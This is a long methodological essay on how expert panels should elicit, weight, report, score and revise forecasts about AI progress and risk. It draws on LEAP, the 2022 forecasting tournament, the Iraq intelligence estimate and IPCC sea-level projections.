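In the two-week schedule, AI systems should forecast during the first four days, before they or the human members see anyone else's numbers. The organisers save the first answer from each run, along with the model's version, the prompt and the sources it searched. They also note whether the system could see market prices or published expert forecasts, since it may have copied its answer from them. They ask for revised forecasts or let different models exchange reasons only after recording all this.

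The next step is to decide how many members the AI systems should count as. Suppose the organisers add ten AI systems to the panel of ten and every system gives the catastrophe 1%. If each system counts as a full member, the panel's mean drops from 8.8% to 4.9%. If the ten count as one member, it drops only to 8.1%. Counting them as one also limits how much they can raise the mean. If all ten had given the catastrophe 40%, the mean would rise to 24.4% if they were counted separately and to 11.6% if they were counted as one.

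Organisers who haven't compared the models' errors can reasonably count all the models together as one voice. To justify more than one, they can give the models a hundred or so questions that resolve within a few months, calculate the correlation between their errors and apply the formula above. Three models with an average correlation of 0.4 would count as 1.7 voices. The organisers should repeat the test when a developer releases a new version. Even models that make different errors about next quarter's car sales may share assumptions about 2040.

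Keeping the AI forecasts in a separate column avoids much of this difficulty. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for political questions, showing forecasts and reasoning from three companies' AI systems beside the forecasts of experts and the Metaculus community. If an AI system's forecast is far from the rest of the panel's, the organisers can put its reasons in the packet for the human members to check. But a system instructed to argue for a scenario shouldn't contribute a forecast, for the same reason a human devil's advocate shouldn't.

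## Reporting a divided panel

Most people who use a panel's forecasts will read only a summary, so if it gives just the median, they won't see the disagreement that the organisers carefully recorded. Adding a range helps, but readers also need to know why the forecasts are spread out. Every member may be unsure, or members may be sure of different things.

### Unsure members and opposed camps

The law of total variance separates these causes. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If Y is the quantity the panel is forecasting and I is a member picked at random, then

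Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I])

When organisers average the members' probability distributions, the variance of the combined distribution equals the average of the members' variances, which measures their uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which measures their disagreement. This is because, if a member's distribution has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, its average squared distance from the panel's mean m is vᵢ + (mᵢ − m)². Averaging this over all members gives the two terms.

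Suppose two panels forecast the share of office jobs that AI will replace by 2035. In the unsure panel, every member expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. In the split panel, half the members expect 18% and half expect 42%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table uses bell-shaped distributions for the members' forecasts.

| | Unsure panel | Split panel |
|---|---|---|
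| Mean forecast | 30% | 30% |
| Within-forecaster variance | 169 | 25 |
| Between-forecaster variance | 0 | 144 |
| Total standard deviation | 13 points | 13 points |
| Chance that the share is between 25% and 35% | 30% | 8% |

A summary that gave only the mean and the total spread would be the same for both. But a ministry that builds a retraining programme for 30% is preparing for the unsure panel's most likely outcome, and for something that both camps in the split panel think improbable. The split panel also gives the ministry something to investigate. If it could find out which camp is right, the standard deviation would fall from 13 points to 5, so it might pay for a test of the camps' main crux before it commits the money. Nobody on the unsure panel claims to have the missing information, so the ministry would do better to choose a programme that it can expand or shrink later. (Both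 camps may of course be overconfident, and then even the right one would leave more than 5 points of uncertainty.)

Publishing the whole pooled distribution doesn't always show whether a panel is divided. If every member of a panel said "about 18% or about 42%, and I can't tell which", the pooled curve would be identical to that of a panel split between those two figures, although the first panel's members agree completely. A ministry that had to decide today could reasonably treat the two panels alike. If it had time to ask questions, the difference would matter, because only the split panel has members who think they know the answer.

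The same arithmetic works for yes-or-no questions, where a forecast of p has a variance of p × (1 − p). For the panel of ten, the total variance is 0.080, of which 0.056 is the members' own uncertainty and 0.024, or about 30%, is disagreement. If all ten members had said 8.8%, the mean and total variance would be the same, but none of the variance would come from disagreement.

On LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that within-forecaster uncertainty explained 49% of the variance across all the questions that let experts give a range, and disagreement between experts explained 51%. The split varied by question. For the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI, uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 53% in forecasts for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that would come from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement accounted for 59% of the variance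 in forecasts for 2030. These percentages depend partly on what the researchers assumed about the extremes, because they had to fit a curve to three numbers from each expert.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

Organisers who report the spread of only the overall forecast can lose a minority scenario, even if they report that spread correctly. The best example is the survey of AI's economic effects that Karger and colleagues published in March 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants forecast the American economy overall, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth, averaged over five years, overall and assuming rapid progress. Growth was about 2.4% when the survey began.

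| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The four groups' overall forecasts for the next few years are almost identical, and someone who saw only those would think that all four expected business as usual. The groups differ more in their forecasts for rapid AI progress, and the economists also disagree more with each other. The middle half of the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 ranged from 2.0% to 3.0% overall, and from 2.9% to 4.5% if progress is rapid.

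The forecasts of labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, widened more. Participation was about 62% at the time, and the median economist expected it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55.0% with rapid progress. But when the researchers pooled the economists' distributions for the rapid scenario, the 10th percentile was about 45% and the 90th about 65%. At 45%, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. The overall forecast hardly shows this possibility because the average economist gave rapid progress only a 14% chance.

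#### Pace or effects

Tom Cunningham concluded from a comparison of growth forecasts in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance again, this time by scenario as well as forecaster.

An example with two invented forecasters illustrates the method. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, for an overall forecast of 4.4%. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with rapid progress and 2.4% without it, for an overall forecast of about 2.8%. If B adopted A's 40%, B's overall forecast would rise to about 3.8%, so most of the gap between them comes from the different probabilities they give rapid progress.

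The real economists showed the opposite pattern. In their growth forecasts for 2025–2029, 16.1% of the total variance came from disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario, and 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. The remaining 84% or so came from each economist's own uncertainty.

This method could overstate disagreement about effects. The researchers had asked for ranges only overall and for rapid progress, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. The method therefore counts disagreement about which of those two will happen as disagreement about effects. The economists did disagree about that, with a quarter giving slow progress a chance of 17% or less and a quarter giving it 60% or more. But the merger can't explain much of the result, because their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were close, at 2.0% and 2.6%. Lowering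 the chance of slow progress from 60% to 17% raises expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

More importantly, two economists who accept "rapid progress" may picture different machines, for instance with or without capable robots. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was limited, since most people who departed from the description did so in the same way. The result also depends on the economists expecting small effects. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, it hardly matters whether its chance is 5% or 20%, but the pace of progress matters a great deal to someone who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 30%.

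Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences had little effect on the growth forecasts.

The split between uncertainty and disagreement also varied widely. Disagreement made up 12% of the variance in economists' forecasts of labour-force participation for 2030, but 40% for 2050. Among the AI specialists, it made up 62% for 2050. LEAP's "roughly half" is therefore an average over certain questions, and organisers should calculate the figure for each question they ask.

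Some disagreements don't appear in forecasts, so an official who read only the forecasts would miss them. Economists and the public gave fairly similar economic forecasts, but 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with only 14% of the economists.

### What each format keeps

No single format shows everything, as the panel of ten illustrates.

| Format | What a reader would see | What a reader could miss |
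|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | The middle half runs from 1% to 1% | Any minority smaller than a quarter of the panel |
| Full distribution | Eight forecasts at 1% and two at 40% | The reasons for the gap |
| Results by camp | Each side's forecast and its case | Members in the middle, if there are any |
| Results by scenario | The risk if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid | How likely each scenario is, unless the organisers add it |
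| Named dissents | Who disagrees, about what and why | How many others privately share the dissenter's view |

Reporting quartiles can show a minority's view if the minority is large enough. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute had also reported that the top quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60%, so careful readers had some warning that the median might be too low.

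Organisers who publish a range have to explain what it measures. Murphy and colleagues give three ranges for the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, which reflects both disagreement among the experts and each expert's own uncertainty. The middle half of the experts' best guesses runs from 9% to 30%, which reflects only disagreement. The typical expert's own range was 9% to 28%, which reflects only uncertainty. The last two ranges are nearly the same, but both are narrower than the first, so a reader who mistook either for the total spread would overestimate how much the experts know.

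Reporting by camp is the clearest choice when the forecasts fall into separate groups. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the 2023 collaboration, in which the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The median of all 22 participants would have been about 2.2%, in the gap between the two groups. Reporting by camp works less well when forecasts are spread evenly, because the organisers have to choose where to divide them and may create camps that didn't exist.

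A report should also include forecasters' reasons, even when their numbers agree. In the same LEAP survey as the programming forecast, some members who gave similar forecasts about AI companies explained them in opposite ways. Some thought high valuations were a bubble, and others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. The two groups would interpret a stock-market crash very differently.

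### How official reports lost their dissents

#### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, the most authoritative kind of joint judgement they make. Most agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) include a long dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which saw no compelling case that Iraq had a coherent nuclear programme. The bureau thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq had done so little to keep the purchases secret. The Energy Department also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, though it agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The Air Force's intelligence director disputed the purpose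 of Iraq's drones.

Readers of the classified document could therefore see who disagreed, about what, and why, though a dissent's placement could make it easy to miss. The State Department's bureau called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this comment was in an annex on page 84, sixty pages after the claims.

The CIA then published an unclassified version, a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (Mathews and Miller, Carnegie Endowment, 2004) compares the two texts. The public version left out the three dissents and usually referred only to what "most analysts" believed. It dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, so opinions read as facts. It also omitted a table of confidence levels, in which the agencies had admitted low confidence in their ability to tell whether Saddam Hussein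 would share weapons with al-Qaeda. At least one cut made Iraq look less dangerous, because it removed a claim that the country probably had genetically engineered biological weapons. But according to *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004), the Senate intelligence committee later found that the public version had exaggerated and distorted the evidence the CIA had given Congress days earlier.

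After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme, so the dissenters had been right to doubt it. But naming dissents could not have corrected the errors that everyone shared. None of the dissents in the key judgements questioned whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors found no stockpiles of those either.

The Parliament of Australia later published the declassified text and underlined every passage missing from the public version. Before releasing a summary, a panel's organisers can likewise underline every passage in the full text that the summary leaves out. If the underlined passages are mostly caveats and minority views, they should rewrite the summary.

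#### Sea level in 2007

In the Iraq case, someone removed named dissents from a text, but a search for consensus can also keep a possibility out of the headline numbers from the start. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) objected that this range left out rapid changes in the flow of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, which models could not yet represent. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres.

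In excerpts published by Grist, Oppenheimer and his co-authors pointed out that scientists had become less sure of their ice-sheet models, yet the published range was narrower than in the previous assessment and its upper end was lower. The summary for policymakers mentioned that the ice sheets might contribute more, and the full chapters explained the limits of the models. But Oppenheimer and his co-authors argued that readers fix on the numbers in a summary. They saw a precedent in forecasts of ozone depletion. Most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions, and assessments played down the uncertainty about them until scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

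A published reply, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The critics' claim about motive is hard to prove, since assessment authors may leave out a number simply because they have no good way to calculate it. Their argument about the range has held up better. *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise* (Abraham, 2013) cites a later study and the IPCC's own updates as evidence that its earlier projections had been too low. But these were also projections, and it will be a long time before anyone can check them against the actual sea level in 2100.

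Oppenheimer and his co-authors suggested that the IPCC could have asked experts for judgements where the models failed, and that governments could commission short reports from competing teams. A panel on AI already collects such judgements. If its published range leaves out a possibility, such as AI automating AI research, the organisers should say so in the same sentence as the range.

#### The International AI Safety Report

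The nearest equivalent for AI is a series of reports that governments requested after a 2023 summit in Britain. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with more than 100 contributing experts. The group had full discretion over the content, although 29 countries and three international bodies each nominated an adviser. The writers acknowledge that some questions remain divisive but describe "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings.

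That may well be accurate, and experts' agreement about what current systems can do is useful information. But the phrase omits how many experts disagree about the remaining questions, and how strongly. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, dismisses the idea. For questions like this, the writers could ask all contributors for a blind probability and print the answers beside the text. This would take little space, and nobody would have to negotiate compromise wording.

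### Belief and plausibility

More radically, Lohn suggests reporting two other numbers, belief and plausibility, instead of relying on a single probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Lohn's die has one star and two blanks on its three visible sides, so the belief in a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. The gap between them represents ignorance. If you had seen all six sides, both numbers would equal the probability.

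Lohn's invented figures for the sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 show how the 250-fold gap could arise from equal belief:

| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Unknown | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

The probability is the supporting evidence divided by the sum of the supporting and opposing evidence. A reader who saw only the last column would think one side had found much stronger signs of danger.

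The main objection is that bounds are hard to score. The Brier score needs one number. Someone who always reports a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100% can never be wrong, but that range gives no information. Lohn admits that there is no evidence yet on whether people judge belief and plausibility more accurately than probability, and that forecasters have had far more practice with probability.

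Bounds are also hard to act on. The ministry in the earlier example should buy its precaution if the chance of the loss is above 4%. Bounds of 0.05% and 50% lie on either side of that threshold, so the ministry needs another rule. If it acts whenever the plausibility is above 4%, it will pay for precautions against almost every danger that nobody understands, but if it acts only when the belief is above 4%, it will ignore nearly all of them.

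Bounds from several experts are also hard to combine. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's belief is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and their combined plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both numbers, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that there are several rules with such different results.

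Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability and to add two questions, one about how strong the evidence for the event is and one about the evidence against it. A panel can do this with little extra work. The organisers can score the probabilities in the usual way and print each member's other two answers beside them without combining them. If the eight members who gave 1% report hardly any evidence either way, their 1% is mostly a starting assumption, and the summary should make that clear.

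## Scoring the panel and revising its scenarios

Some of a panel's questions resolve within a few years of its report. Organisers can use the answers to judge how good the forecasts were and which scenarios have become more or less likely. Both judgements are harder than they look, and the 2022 tournament shows why most clearly.

### The first 38 answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 tournament questions with known outcomes, which covered weapons, green technology and AI. The biggest surprises were in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

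| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did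 in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its top sixth.

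Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast may have done slightly better than "no change", but it did not beat the trend. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A formula that never predicts a surprise does well on such questions until a surprise happens, so its score is a poor reason to discard a scenario about sudden change. Organisers should still publish the formulas' scores beside the panel's, because a panel that can't beat them on routine questions should be modest about its forecasts on those questions.

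The specialists forecast the pace of AI over three years more accurately than the superforecasters did. But short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk, so the scores are no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI or the specialists' 3%. One of the questions due in 2030 comes a little closer to this dispute. The experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

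Later evidence on the pace of AI supports this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he also rates his own forecasts as too slow.

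### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP then asked its panel whether AI would solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by three dates. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' answers:

| By the end of | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Top tenth began at |
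|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 44.5% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65.4% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Anthropic's model Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library independently verified it the next day, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

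A reader who saw only the median for 2027 would have thought such a proof improbable, without learning from the upper quartile that a quarter of the experts gave it at least a 20% chance. If the question resolves "yes", a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81, one of 20% gets 0.64 and one of 44.5% gets 0.31 (lower is better), but one such result isn't enough to conclude that 10% was the wrong forecast.

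The panel's reasons are more useful than its scores. Experts with high forecasts cited the Olympiad gold medals and a statement by the head of DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Many of those with low forecasts argued that current AI could apply known techniques but could not produce the new concepts such a problem requires. Now that this argument has failed a hard test, an organiser can search the record for other forecasts that depended on it, such as those about AI doing original research in physics, and ask the members who made them whether they still hold them.

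#### How the question resolves

The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have resolved the question yet. Murphy and colleagues' published rule requires, for a "yes", credible reports from the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. If there are no credible reports, the answer is "no".

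The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a "found and formally verified" proof a moment of enormous historic significance. It also says that rigorous human understanding has yet to follow, and defends the "unhurried nature" of the institute's evaluation. The prize rules require that at least two years pass after a solution appears in a qualifying outlet and that mathematicians generally accept it, so no prize for this proof can come before late November 2028.

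LEAP's rule requires a report, not a prize, so "yes" seems the natural answer for all three dates. But the wording is open to dispute, as some panellists anticipated. LEAP records that many members with low forecasts cited the two-year rule and thought it made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, whatever AI achieved. Their forecasts therefore partly reflected how long they expected a committee to take. Someone who gave AI a 50% chance of finding a proof by 2027, and official recognition a 10% chance of then coming in time, would have answered 5% and looked sceptical about AI.

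Small changes in wording can matter even more. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that a mathematician developed with Claude may not count. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. For each of a scenario's warning signs, organisers should ask separately whether it will happen and when a named institution will recognise it.

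### Early answers are a biased sample

Other LEAP forecasts also look too low so far. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that by May 2026, METR's result for the Mythos model had almost reached the software task length that the median expert and superforecaster expected by the end of the year. An OpenAI model had already reached the panel's median 2030 forecast for a hard programming test.

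The answers that arrive first will make the panel look as if it always underestimates AI, even if its probabilities are right. The Millennium question for 2027 could resolve as "yes" on any day, but it can't resolve as "no" until the last day of 2027. If a panel correctly gives each of twenty unrelated events a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, perhaps one will have happened after a year. Organisers who score only the questions with answers will then find that every event they score happened, despite the panel's 10% forecast. The Olympiad question has the same problem, because it asked for the year in which AI would win gold.

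The remedy is to fix the scoring date in advance and score every question due by then, including those where nothing happened. Organisers can also measure how far events have progressed along a scenario instead of counting hits. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this for AI 2027, their own detailed scenario of very rapid progress from 2025 to 2027. They estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, and raised this to about 75% in a preliminary update in July 2026. The 2025 figure was higher when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they trust that method less.

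The authors were grading themselves, but their result is consistent with Todd's. AI has progressed more slowly than in one of the best-known rapid scenarios, but faster than most forecasters expected. A panel that had kept the rapid scenario at a low probability would now have good reason to raise that probability, and would need a way to decide by how much.

### How far evidence should move a scenario

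Suppose a panel gives rapid progress a 5% chance. Its members agree beforehand that a certain result has an 80% chance of appearing next year if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. Imagine 1,000 possible futures. Progress is rapid in 50 of them, and the result appears in 40 of those. It also appears in 190 of the other 950. Progress is therefore rapid in 40 of the 230 futures where the result appears, so seeing the result raises the probability of rapid progress from 5% to about 17%.

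The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the scenario / chance of it otherwise)

The old odds are 1 to 19, or 5%. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or 17%. Rapid progress is still unlikely, but a ministry that should act above 4% no longer has reason to hesitate because the estimate is close to its threshold.

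The panel must also lower its forecast if the result doesn't appear. The result is absent in 10 of the rapid futures and 760 of the others, so the probability falls to 1.3%. Organisers who update only on evidence for a scenario will raise its probability year after year, whether or not it is true.

#### Why related results don't multiply

Three independent results of this strength would take the odds to 64 to 19 and the probability to 77%. But AI results are rarely independent. If a new model does unexpectedly well on one mathematics test, it will probably do well on the next two whether or not the wider scenario is true, so the second and third results add little evidence to the first.

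The four AI results in the 2022 tournament show how large the mistake can be. The experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying these factors gives about 65, which would take someone from no preference between the groups to 98% confidence that the experts were the better guide to AI. But all four results probably reflect a single development, the rapid improvement of large language models. If three of them added no evidence to the fourth, that confidence should be between 68% and 79%.

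To avoid double counting, organisers can take the results in order and ask members to judge each one as if they already knew the earlier ones. If the second test result is only 1.5 times as likely under rapid progress once the first is known, the combined factor is 6, not 16, and the 5% rises to 24%. The Riemann and Navier–Stokes results need the same treatment because both reflect recent growth in AI's mathematical ability.

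Very low starting probabilities cause a different problem. A member who gives a scenario one chance in a billion would need evidence about ten million times as likely under the scenario as without it to reach even 1%, and a member who starts at 0% could not raise it on any evidence. Before accepting such a number, organisers should ask what the member would have to see to change it.

### Questions that resolve late or never

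For questions with a known answer, LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities and a corresponding rule for ranges. The rule for ranges penalizes a 25th-percentile estimate three times as much for being too high as for being too low by the same amount. Both rules reward honest answers on average. Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top performers can weaken this incentive, because a forecaster who wants to come first does better by gambling on an extreme forecast.

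Most questions that matter for a minority scenario will have no answer for decades. LEAP plans to ask its members for their best estimate of the current value when no data exist on a question's due date. For questions this can't resolve, the institute is testing ways to score forecasters against one another, including reciprocal scoring, which it used in 2022.

Organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters who can't communicate. Each member predicts the other group's median forecast, and earns more the closer the prediction is. Members have no number to copy, so they have to work out what capable people would conclude from the evidence, most simply by studying it themselves. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Karger and others in which pooled expert forecasts of a similar form proved accurate.

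The method rewards agreement with other forecasters, whether or not they are right. If both groups have read the same three sceptical papers, both can score well by repeating them. Member B of the earlier panel gives rapid progress a 40% probability. If he is certain that the other group's median will be 1%, his best answer is also 1%, which reflects nothing he knows about automated AI research. If he sees a 30% chance that the other group will find the same evidence and settle on 40%, his best answer under a squared-error score is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 1%, or 12.7%. Forecasters therefore have reason to report a minority view only as far as they expect the other group to share it, and evidence that only one person has counts least.

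Organisers should ask members for their own probabilities separately from their predictions of their peers' forecasts, and pay only for the predictions. Since members then earn no money for their own probabilities, prizes for well-argued reasons are a sensible addition. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) collected both kinds of forecast in a survey of 67 experts about computers with subjective experience. Both groups should include people who take the minority scenario seriously. Organisers should also try the method on questions that resolve within a year to see whether the members who predict their peers well also predict events well.

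### Keeping, merging and dropping scenarios

Without rules, a panel usually drops a scenario because people have grown tired of it, or keeps it because somebody influential likes it. Nobody has tested the procedure proposed below as a whole, but each part addresses a problem described above.

When the organisers adopt a scenario, they write a one-page card with its description, every member's first probability, and three to five warning signs with dates and resolution rules. Members estimate how likely each sign is if the scenario is true and if it is not. They record these figures in advance because almost anyone can explain why a result was to be expected once it is known. The signs should include cruxes as well as the red flags that most members think improbable.

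The panel holds a review every six months and within two weeks of any red flag. The same members answer the same questions again before seeing one another's answers. Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeatedly surveying one panel may help separate genuine updating from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. The cards make this easier. If a member said a result would be four times as likely under rapid progress, but her forecast stays at 5% after it appears, the organisers can ask her why. She may have a good reason, such as a leak of the test questions.

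| Decision | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Merge two scenarios | No warning sign would tell them apart in time, and readers would prepare for both in the same way |
| Split a scenario | One part of it has arrived and another part shows no sign of arriving |
| Drop a scenario | Its deadline has passed, an event has ruled it out, or every member has put it below the threshold for action at two reviews in a row |
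| Restore a scenario | One of its warning signs occurs, a member brings a new fact that takes them above the threshold, or the reason for dropping it proves false |

The threshold should come from the decisions that readers face. If a precaution is worth taking whenever a scenario's probability is above 0.4%, a scenario at 1% belongs on the list, even if the panel finds it dull. The rule refers to every member because a median can hide a minority view. The organisers keep the card of a dropped scenario and continue to check its warning signs, which takes little effort.

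LEAP's rapid scenario could be split. It combines AI that does years of research in days with robots that can mend the plumbing in any home, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be evidence about the research ability but hardly any about the robots. Splitting or merging scenarios can accidentally change the probabilities, because people tend to give a higher total to a list of parts than to the whole. Organisers should therefore ask for the total first. If members gave two mutually exclusive scenarios 3% and 4% but give the merged one 5%, they have to explain why the total fell by 2 percentage points.

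#### Scenarios that nothing could remove

Because one determined member can keep a scenario on the list, its supporters must name at least one observation, with a date, that would cut their own probability by half or more. A supporter who says that no possible result would lower the forecast can't claim that any result should raise it, since the possible changes have to average to zero. If the supporters can't name such an observation, the panel removes the scenario from the forecasting list. The panel can still keep it on a list of contingencies, without a probability, if it could happen and would do great damage.

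Time passing without the predicted event is also evidence against a scenario. Suppose B's 40% for rapid progress by the end of 2030 is spread evenly over five years, with 8 percentage points for each year from 2026. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, 24 of those points are gone. That leaves 16 of the 76 points still possible, so his forecast should be about 21%. If he still says 40%, either he has new evidence or he has moved the date without saying so. He may move it, but the old date stays on the card beside the new one. A scenario whose supporters have postponed it twice without new evidence loses its protection and needs a second member to vouch for it.
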